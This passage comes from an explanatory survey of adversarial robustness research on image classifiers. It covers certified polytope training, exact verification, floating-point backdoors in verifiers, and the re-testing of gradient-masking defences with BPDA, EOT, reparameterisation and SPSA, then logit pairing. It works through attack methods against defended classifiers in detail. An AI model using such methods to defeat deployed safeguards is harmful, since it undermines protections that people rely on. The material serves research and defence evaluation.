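No attack within the budget can raise the real loss above this value. With two classes, the first network above has a loss of 0.20 on the clean input, where the margin is 1.5. Its loss on the bound is 0.47, which is also its true worst-case loss. The second network has a loss of 0.83 on the bound but a true worst-case loss of 0.58, so training on the bound would penalize it for a weakness it does not have.

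PGD training errs in the other direction, because its attack may miss the worst change and so understate the loss. Polytope training lowers an upper bound on the loss, so the true loss cannot exceed that bound. It also needs no search during training, because J is an ordinary function of the weights. Its gradient can be computed without finding the true worst image, whereas Danskin's theorem requires finding that image for PGD.

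Training also tightens the bound by changing the network. The loss falls when fewer units are unstable, so the network learns weights that reduce their number as well as classify the images. Ordinary training doesn't penalize unstable units, and the bound is usually too loose to be useful on networks trained that way.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for an image covers every altered version within the budget, including those no known attack would find. An adaptive attacker cannot get around it by knowing the weights, the training method or how the bound is calculated. Gradient masking does not affect the certificate, because the proof does not depend on an attack failing. This guarantee is much stronger than any the detectors could support, but each new image needs its own certificate.

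The attacker can still try images that have no certificate, changes larger than ε, or changes that look small and that another norm would allow. An L∞ certificate at 0.1 does not cover turning one pixel from black to white or rotating a digit by 20°.

The last weakness is in the software, which rounds numbers, while the proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploited rounding errors to build networks whose real robustness differed from what a supposedly exact verifier computed. Even the order of addition can change a result. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ twice gives 2⁵³, because the computer rounds away each 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2⁵³ + 2.

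A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from the machine that ran the proof, so its rounding may differ. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) studied this problem in deployed networks. According to Szász's slides for the car-parts maker Continental (2025), no existing verifier gave guarantees that held under floating-point arithmetic, and the researchers built backdoors that exploited the mismatch. Later slides for Continental (2026) describe a new verifier that allows for different orders of addition. To use such a backdoor, an attacker must first tamper with the network, which is a different threat model from altering an image. In an untampered network, rounding matters mainly when a margin is very close to zero.

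### Results on small networks

Wong and Kolter's MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 100 units. Besides MNIST and SVHN, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale photographs of clothing in ten classes. All budgets below are in L∞.

| Dataset | Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
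| MNIST | 0.1 | Standard | 98.9% | 18.3% | 0% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Polytope | 98.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Standard | 90.6% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Polytope | 78.3% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Standard | 84.0% | 16.6% | 0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Polytope | 79.6% | 66.3% | 59.3% |

The SVHN figures come from the table in the final version; its text gives 65.5% under PGD and 57.9% certified.

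True robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns. For polytope training on MNIST, these are only 1.7 percentage points apart, so there is little uncertainty about the result. The gap is 7 points on SVHN, where either the bound is looser or PGD misses more adversarial examples. The zeros for standard training mean only that the bound could not certify any images as robust, since PGD failed to find adversarial examples for some of them.

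Training for the guarantee lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on MNIST but by 12 points on Fashion-MNIST. The perturbation budgets were also modest, since 0.1 is a third of the usual budget for MNIST and 0.01 is about a third of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

### Rejecting images without a certificate

Wong and Kolter also showed that the same calculation can serve as a detector. Suppose a system receives an image that someone may have altered by up to ε. If the system can certify the received image, every image within ε of it gets the same class, including the unaltered original, so the alteration has not changed the class. A system that rejects every image it can't certify therefore accepts no adversarial example altered by up to ε. Neither feature squeezing nor MagNet had such a guarantee.

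This detector also rejects harmless images that the network classifies correctly but cannot certify. These made up 4.0% of the clean test images on MNIST, 12.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 20.3% on SVHN. By Carlini and Wagner's standard, all three rates are far too high for practical use. An attacker can also cause false alarms by moving an image so close to a class boundary that the system can no longer certify it, even though the label is still right. The guarantee does not help with images that the network misclassifies before anyone alters them.

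### Scaling to larger networks

The backward pass is quick for a single output, but finding ℓ and u requires one for every hidden unit. The method sums the absolute values in a separate list of weights for each unit, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the network's size. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) replaced these sums with random estimates, so the computation grows only linearly with the network's size.

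The estimates use the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but often produces extreme values. Multiplying the entries of a list by independent standard Cauchy numbers and adding the products gives a total that also has a Cauchy distribution, scaled by the sum of the entries' absolute values. For the list (3, −4), the total behaves like 7 times a single standard Cauchy number. Half of all standard Cauchy numbers lie between −1 and 1, so the median absolute value of many such totals is close to 7. The network therefore only has to process a fixed number of random lists, however many units it has.

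Wong and colleagues used 50 random projections in most experiments. On MNIST, 10 gave comparable test results, and a pass through the training data took less than a minute on one graphics card. In a separate test on one convolutional layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate from random projections took under a second for 4.2 million.

An estimate can be too low, so it does not prove anything. Wong and colleagues use the estimate for training and point out that one can compute the exact bound at test time, when gradients no longer have to be stored. If even that takes too much computation, a different estimator gives a bound that holds with high probability. For the original MNIST network, they calculate that ten sets of 200 random vectors limit the chance of an invalid bound to 1%, but each estimate then needs a safety margin of about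 28%.

They also extended the method beyond plain ReLU networks. Each type of layer gets its own rule for the backward pass, and software combines the rules automatically. This let them train residual networks, in which skip connections carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it. Batch normalisation also fits the framework once its statistics are fixed, but it loosened the bound because it centres the inputs to ReLU units near zero, where the units are unstable.

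The table shows Wong and colleagues' results for single networks. The previous best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 2/255 was 20%.

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 61.1% | 47.3% |
| Large | 2/255 | 68.7% | 53.4% |
| Residual | 2/255 | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| Small | 8/255 | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Large | 8/255 | 19.4% | 16.6% |
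| Residual | 8/255 | 28.7% | 21.8% |

At 8/255 the guarantee has little practical value. The best single network misclassifies more than 70% of clean images, in a task where guessing gets 10% right. At the same budget, the wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. That figure is not a proven bound, but a better attack would have to cut it by more than half before the certified network did better.

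The large network did better than the small one at a perturbation budget of 2/255 but worse at 8/255. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, in which the term ε‖v̂₁‖₁ penalises large weights more heavily as the budget grows. Training often drove whole filters to zero, so the network did not use its full capacity.

The method needs only small changes to handle a different norm. For L2 attacks, the third term of J uses the Euclidean length of v̂₁, and Gaussian random numbers replace the Cauchy ones. With an L2 budget of 1.58 on MNIST, a small network trained on the exact bound had 88.1% clean accuracy and 43.5% certified accuracy. This budget is demanding because it is a little more than half the distance between Goodfellow's 4 and 9.

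### Cascades and a gap in their guarantee

Wong and colleagues trained several networks in sequence to make up for the lost capacity. Each new network learned only from the training images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the system tries the networks in order and returns the first certified prediction.

With residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using a cascade raised certified accuracy from 53.9% to 63.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 68.3% to 64.1%. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 21.8% to 29.1%. On MNIST at 0.1, the best cascade had certified and clean accuracy of 96.9%, while the best single network had certified accuracy of 96.3%. Wong and colleagues present the certified figures as lower bounds on accuracy under any attack within the perturbation budget.

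That does not follow from how the cascade chooses its answer. Suppose the budget is 1 and the image is the point 0, with true class B. The first network outputs A above −0.5 and B elsewhere, so it cannot certify the point 0. The second network outputs B everywhere, so it certifies B and the cascade is correct.

An attacker moves the point to 0.9. Everything within 1 of this point lies above −0.5, so the first network certifies A, and the cascade stops and returns the wrong answer. Both certificates are valid, but each covers only one network, and the attacker has changed which network answers. An image that the first network certifies correctly can also be vulnerable, because a small change may remove that certificate and pass the decision to a later network that certifies a wrong class.

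The cascade figures show how often some network in the cascade certified the correct class on a clean image, which is not a lower bound on the cascade's robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues ran no attacks because they considered them unnecessary for verified results, so their experiments do not show how often this difference matters. The single-network figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy.

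### Exact verification of the trained networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how loose the polytope bound was by computing the true answer. They gave each unstable unit a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a), z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·a, z ≥ 0

If a = 1, these conditions force z = ẑ, and if a = 0, they force z = 0, so they describe a ReLU exactly. If a could also take values between 0 and 1, the conditions would describe Wong and Kolter's triangle again. In the second hand-worked network, the solver handles the on and off cases separately. The two units cancel in both cases, so it returns the true minimum of 0.25.

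The number of on-off combinations can double with each unstable unit, so exact verification may take too long to be practical. Tjeng and colleagues reduced the work by first bounding each unit with interval arithmetic, then using slower linear programs only for units it could not show to be stable. They also limited the solver to 1,200 seconds per image. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has 4,804 ReLU units, but for a typical image only about 121 were unstable at a budget of 0.1. More than 95% of images needed no branching. Verification averaged 3.5 seconds per image, and the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

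The table gives accuracies for polytope-trained networks. Where the exact column has a range, the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Dataset | Network | L∞ budget | Clean | PGD | Exact | Polytope bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small | 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| MNIST | Small | 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| MNIST | Small | 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
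| MNIST | Large | 0.3 | 88.8% | 80.3% | 75.8–75.9% | 58.0% |
| MNIST | Small | 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 2/255 | 60.9% | 51.8% | 49.8–50.2% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | 8/255 | 27.1% | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% | 21.5% |

The figures differ slightly from those of Wong and colleagues for similar networks, perhaps because the weights were not always the same.

The bound understated true robustness by 1.4 percentage points in the first row and by 13.5 points at a budget of 0.4. Of the two MNIST networks at 0.3, the small one had 7 points higher certified accuracy, but the large one was slightly more robust. Choosing between networks by this bound can therefore favour a less robust network because it is easier to certify.

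Some of the gap comes from the range of pixel values allowed, not from the triangles. The polytope calculation described above lets every pixel move by ε in both directions, even beyond black or white. Tjeng and colleagues excluded such impossible images. This could matter a good deal on MNIST, where most pixels are already black or white.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, exact verification raised the residual network's certified accuracy by only about one point. The low accuracy therefore reflects a weak network, and any further improvement had to come from training.

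Exact verification also showed that PGD overstated the small network's robust accuracy on MNIST, by 0.3 percentage points at a budget of 0.1 and by 9.8 points at 0.4. PGD usually found adversarial examples close to the original image but often missed those near the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have its adversarial examples near that edge, so that it seems robust when tested with PGD but is not.

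The certificates are also closely fitted to the training budget. On the MNIST network trained at 0.1, the number of unstable units rose sharply once the budget passed 0.102. The network may still resist somewhat larger changes, but this quickly becomes harder to prove.

Tjeng and colleagues also trained a network of the same small design with PGD at 0.1 on MNIST. It had 99.0% clean accuracy, and its true robust accuracy was between 92.8% and 95.8%, compared with exactly 95.6% for the polytope-trained network. The two may therefore be about equally robust, and the clearest benefit of polytope training on this small task was to make robustness easier to prove. The PGD-trained network had 546 unstable units for a typical image and took 136 seconds per image to verify, compared with 3.5 seconds for the polytope-trained network.

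## Gradient masking and the re-testing of published defences, 2018

Polytope training could certify only small networks or small perturbation budgets, and most new defences came with no proof of robustness. Their proposers instead showed that strong attacks such as PGD and C&W failed against them. In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 13 papers on defences, and Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine of them.

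Athalye and colleagues chose papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two defences with provable guarantees, as well as ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box robustness. They included local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure for detecting adversarial examples, although it was not intended as a defence. They first reproduced the robustness originally claimed against weaker attacks, then attacked each defence under the threat model set out in its paper.

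| Defence | Masking | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | L2, 0.005 (scaled) | Over 60% | 0% |
| LID | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | None | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | Graph only | 0% |
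| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | L∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | L2, 0.005 (scaled) | About 96% | 55% |
| PGD training | None found | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking built into a defence's design, as distinct from masking that a network learns, as in FGSM training.

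### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful slope. Many of these defences put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). The preprocessor must not spoil legitimate images, so g(x) is close to x. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) takes advantage of this. The attacker runs g as usual to get the output, but treats it as if g(x) = x when computing the gradient:

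∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to 0 or 1 with a cut-off of 0.5, and the classifier's loss on the rounded value z is (z + 1)². The pixel starts at 0.40, which rounds to 0 and gives a loss of 1. The attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.15. A tiny change leaves the rounded value at 0, so the true gradient is 0 and PGD cannot make progress. BPDA uses the slope of the loss at z = 0, which is 2, so it raises the pixel. With steps of 0.06, the pixel moves to 0.46, which still rounds to 0, and then to 0.52, which rounds to 1 and increases the loss to 4.

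The attacker has to keep the rounding when computing the output. With a budget of 0.08, the pixel could reach only 0.48. An attack that ignored the rounding altogether would show the loss rising from 1.96 to 2.19, while the defended classifier's loss stayed at 1.

BPDA can also use a stand-in other than the identity. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value v into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if v is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding on the backward pass with min(max(v − k/10, 0), 1), which changes gradually. The original paper's attack had left 50% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031, but BPDA left none. BPDA also reduced the accuracy of a version trained against the original attack from 80% to 30%. This was well below PGD training without the encoding, so training against a weak attack had lost some of the benefit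 of adversarial training.

The input transformations included JPEG compression and quilting, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones. BPDA with the identity as the stand-in was enough against JPEG compression, but quilting also required averaging over its random choices. A poor stand-in can weaken the attack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that networks trained to imitate image transformations produced weaker attacks than the identity did.

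LID scores an image by its distances to its nearest neighbours inside the network. These neighbours change as an attack alters the image, which misleads gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues therefore made high-confidence adversarial examples on the undefended classifier, without using gradients through LID. The detector accepted 97% of these, compared with 98% of clean images.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

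A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time it runs, so a step that works for one random choice may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients over many random choices t:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), a method for making objects that fool a classifier from many angles. In 82 of 100 photographs, the classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle made with this method as a rifle.

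The resizing defence scales a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its proposers attacked a small fixed set of these and considered a much larger attack computationally impossible. EOT draws new combinations at each step, so it does not have to cover them all. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

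Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a defence that switches off units at random but is more likely to keep those with large outputs. They averaged gradients over the randomness, but most of their tests took only one FGSM step. The defence also divides each surviving unit's output by 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, where p is the unit's probability of selection in each of r draws. With p = 0.0001 and r = 100, the divisor is about 0.01. Athalye and colleagues found that dividing by numbers near zero made the gradients explode. They corrected this, averaged ten gradients at each step, and reduced accuracy to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

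### Vanishing gradients and reparameterisation

Some defences run a long optimisation loop on the image before classifying it. To differentiate through the loop, an attacker has to multiply the effects of all its steps. Over 200 steps, the gradient shrinks to less than a billionth of its original size if each step scales it by 0.9, and grows almost 200-million-fold if each step scales it by 1.1.

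Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) used such a loop in *Defense-GAN*. They trained a generator G to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic digit. For each input x, the defence takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten starting points to find the z that brings G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. They argued that the loop itself makes white-box attacks difficult. For one MNIST classifier, accuracy under FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.3 rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. They took this as a gain in robustness, but a longer loop would also give the attacker a worse gradient.

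Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the defence g leaves its outputs unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then needs only the gradient of f(h(z)). For Defense-GAN, h is the generator, and the attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong. This succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 distortion 1.46 times that for an undefended network.

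However, the attack assumed that the loop would find the closest image perfectly. The real loop often moved the adversarial image to a different output of the generator, which undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA on the real defence, but reduced its accuracy only to 55%. A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reduced it to 3% with an attack that searched over z but added random noise to G(z) and averaged over it, so that the examples would still work despite the loop's errors.

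The scaled perturbation budget of 0.0051 in these attacks is larger than it looks. On a 784-pixel image, it equals an ordinary L2 distance of 4.0. That is more than the distance between Goodfellow's images of a 4 and a 9, so some of the altered digits may really have changed class.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. Each contradicts something that must hold if the attack is working properly.

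| Result | Why it suggests a faulty test |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack has more chances to raise the loss, so it has probably got stuck. |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too. |
| Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class. |
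| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | The examples exist, so the gradient is a poor guide to them. |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed by the smaller budget is still allowed. |

Several of the original papers showed these signs. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but 67% when the adversarial examples came from another network. Samangouei and colleagues ran the C&W attack with no limit on L2 distance, and it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time. The same signs can expose accidental masking. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative attack on a network trained on voting data did not become steadily more successful as the budget grew. The researchers traced zero gradients in other networks to floating-point arithmetic.

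A defence can show none of these signs and still be unsound, as Athalye and colleagues warned. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and whose proposers had found none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at an L∞ budget of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%, but under EOT with 25 samples its accuracy was 44.5%, worse than the network without noise.

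Masking still appeared in defences proposed after the ICLR re-tests, including logit pairing. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) re-tested thirteen later defences, found that existing techniques were enough to attack them, and blamed poor testing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe masking in a defence that combines randomness with an ensemble. They cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11% at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

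### Attacks without gradients

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, explains why people keep building defences that mask gradients. The true adversarial risk L(θ) is the worst-case loss that PGD training tries to minimise. Researchers instead measure L̂(θ, f), the average loss under a particular attack f. Uesato and colleagues call the difference obscurity:

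obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Choosing defences by their measured risk has the same flaw as FGSM training, because a defence can score well either by being robust or by making adversarial examples hard for the attack to find. Testing more images does not help, because the error comes from the attack, not the sample size.

To measure obscurity, Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a slope from the network's outputs alone. The attacker picks a random direction v, with each entry either +1 or −1, and compares the loss J a short distance δ either way:

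g = v · (J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)) / 2δ

Suppose J = 3x₁ + x₂ for two pixels. The direction (1, 1) gives the estimate (4, 4), and (1, −1) gives (2, −2). Their average is (3, 1), the exact gradient. The attacker averages many such estimates, takes a step, and brings the image back within the allowed budget if the step exceeded it. Because δ is not infinitely small, SPSA can detect a jump in J caused by rounding, provided some pixels are close enough to a cut-off.

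SPSA needs a great deal of computation. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps, which requires up to 1.6 million runs of the network for one image. SPSA reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier with JPEG compression from 15% to 0% at an L∞ budget of 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby, from 75% to 10%. They tested PixelDefend on only 100 images because of the computation required, but the result is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues obtained with BPDA.

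A test can also overstate robustness when there is no gradient masking. The high-level guided denoiser cleans images with a neural network. Uesato and colleagues replicated its "white-box" test, which used adversarial examples made for the classifier without the denoiser, and measured 75% accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255. Ordinary PGD on the complete system reduced accuracy to 0%. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, got the same result at 4/255. They argue that resisting an attacker who is unaware of the defence has little value, since any serious attacker would consider that there might be one.

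### The check on PGD training

Athalye and colleagues' attacks left the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031, in line with the original claim. More than half the images still had adversarial examples, so "not broken" means only that the claimed accuracy held up. PGD training adds no rounding, randomness or optimisation loop that would distort the gradient, and Mądry and colleagues had already checked for all five warning signs. The claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

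PGD training could still have produced masked gradients, as FGSM training had, so Uesato and colleagues tried SPSA on their own PGD-trained network. At 8/255, its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the 1,000 images tested. They called this far from conclusive, since both attacks might miss the same examples. But if the network's robustness came only from masked gradients, its accuracy should have been lower under SPSA. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for a later adversarially trained network, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA.

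Athalye and colleagues cautioned that success on CIFAR-10 might not carry over to larger images and more classes, because Kurakin and colleagues had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet. They also noted that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited robustness in other norms, citing Sharma and Chen's L1-based attack on the MNIST network.

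## Logit pairing and the attacks that re-tested it, 2018 to 2020

PGD training had withstood attacks on CIFAR-10, but nobody had made it work well on ImageNet. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow applied it to ImageNet and proposed strengthening it with logit pairing, which adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the logits of two images. They also proposed two methods that need no attacked images and take much less compute.

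### The three losses

Let Z(x) be the logits for image x, and let d be an L2 measure of the distance between two logit vectors. C is the cross-entropy loss, and λ is the weight of the new term.

| Method | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) | C on clean and attacked images + λ · average of d(Z(x), Z(x′)) |
| Clean logit pairing (CLP) | C on clean images + λ · average of d(Z(x₁), Z(x₂)) |
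| Logit squeezing (LSQ) | C on clean images + λ · average of d(Z(x), 0) |

In ALP, x′ is the attacked version of x. In CLP, x₁ and x₂ are two training images picked at random. CLP and LSQ also add Gaussian noise to the training images.

The reasoning behind ALP is that PGD training teaches the network that an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but not that it shows the same cat as the clean photograph. Suppose a network gives the clean photograph logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, and the attacked one 3 and 2. It classifies both correctly, but the pairing term still penalises the difference between their logits. Kannan and colleagues argued that this pushes the network to rely on features such as the position of the cat's ears, and to ignore whatever the attack changed.

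CLP is harder to justify because it pairs random images, which usually show different things. If a cat gets logits of (10, 0) and a dog (0, 10), the squared distance between them is 200. If they get (2, 0) and (0, 2), the squared distance is only 8, and both labels are still right. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by making all its logits smaller. LSQ penalizes large logits directly. Kannan and colleagues compared LSQ with label smoothing, an older technique that trains a network to be less certain and gives a little robustness.

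Smaller logits do not protect a network by themselves. Dividing every logit by 5 does not change which one is largest for any image, so the same adversarial examples still work. Any real robustness would have to come from some other change that the penalty causes during training.

CLP and LSQ were attractive because they need about as much computation as ordinary training. On MNIST, at an L∞ budget of 0.3, LSQ had 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for PGD training. On SVHN, at 12/255, CLP had 39.1% under ten-step PGD, compared with 44.4% for PGD training. Kannan and colleagues also found that adding Gaussian noise in training, with no penalty, raised MNIST accuracy under PGD from nearly 0% to about 25%. They took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might help, but the attack could equally have been too weak.

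### The ImageNet claim

The main result was for ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 16/255, under targeted attacks of at most ten steps. An Inception v3 network with ALP kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for the same group's PGD training without pairing. The paper's abstract compares 27.9% with 1.5%, but the 1.5% comes from an older method. A larger network, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% with ALP, compared with 1.6% for label smoothing and 0.1% for mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Clean accuracy fell slightly, to 72%.

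Kannan and colleagues also used an ALP-trained network to make adversarial examples for other networks. These transfer attacks cut the accuracy of an ImageNet network defended by ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. This finding holds whether or not ALP is robust.

### The attack of July 2018

Kannan and colleagues released code and some trained networks, and Engstrom and colleagues attacked one of the networks, a residual network trained with ALP. The released test code ran PGD for 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

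At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attacker's randomly chosen class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget, so ALP added almost no robustness.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released and were now investigating. The differences were substantial. The released network was a ResNet-50 that worked on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, according to the attack's code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, add that it had learned its labels from clean images only, whereas Kannan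 and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The July attack therefore broke the ALP network that the public could download, but did not directly test the 27.9% figure, which outsiders could not check.

Neither a result of that investigation nor a retraction seems to have appeared. However, Kurakin and Goodfellow helped write the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, which list the papers by Engstrom and colleagues and by Mosbach and colleagues among those that exposed incorrect or incomplete tests. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to release the model they tested, because a different one is much less useful for comparison. They also advise doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, a check that the released ALP network would have failed. They point out that few realistic attackers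 could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Why the attack needed more steps

Engstrom and colleagues looked to the training loss for an explanation. PGD training lowers the loss on attacked images, while the ALP loss also includes the loss on clean ones. Kannan and colleagues had also trained with targeted attacks, which search for the image most likely to receive one chosen label. That image may not have the highest loss, so the network no longer trains against its worst case.

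The clean images are probably not the main problem. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images gave about the same robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as training on attacked images alone. The evidence on targeted attacks is mixed (see their results for a larger dataset below).

The clearest evidence came from the loss surface, which shows how the loss changes as the image changes. Engstrom and colleagues plotted it around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random direction. Around some images, ALP had made the surface bumpier and had lowered the loss close to the original image. PGD follows the local slope upward, so small bumps can delay it or send it the wrong way. The attack generally took more steps on the ALP network than on an ordinary one, but it still succeeded.

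ALP can produce such a surface for much the same reason that FGSM training does. The pairing term compares the clean image only with the image that a short attack finds, so the network can reduce the penalty by making that attack fail.

### Tuned steps and thousands of restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three methods in October 2018. Kannan and colleagues had not released any CLP or LSQ networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They tried attacks with many combinations of step size and number of steps, then repeated the best one from many random starting points.

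The figures below are accuracies on 1,000 random test images under untargeted attacks. The L∞ perturbation budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is twice the usual one, which partly explains why even adversarial training does badly there. "Mixed" means adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, and "attacked only" means PGD training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it.

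| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| LSQ | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP alone | 98.5% | 96.0% | 88.9% | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Mixed | 99.1% | 95.6% | 88.2% | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
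| Mixed, with ALP | 98.3% | 97.2% | 89.9% | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Attacked only | 98.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Attacked only, with ALP | 98.4% | 96.6% | 85.7% | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The default attack on MNIST takes 40 steps of 0.01 from one starting point. The strongest takes 200 steps of 0.196, each almost two thirds of the perturbation budget, from 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10, the default attack takes 10 steps of 2/255, and the strongest takes 400 steps of 4/255 from 100 starting points.

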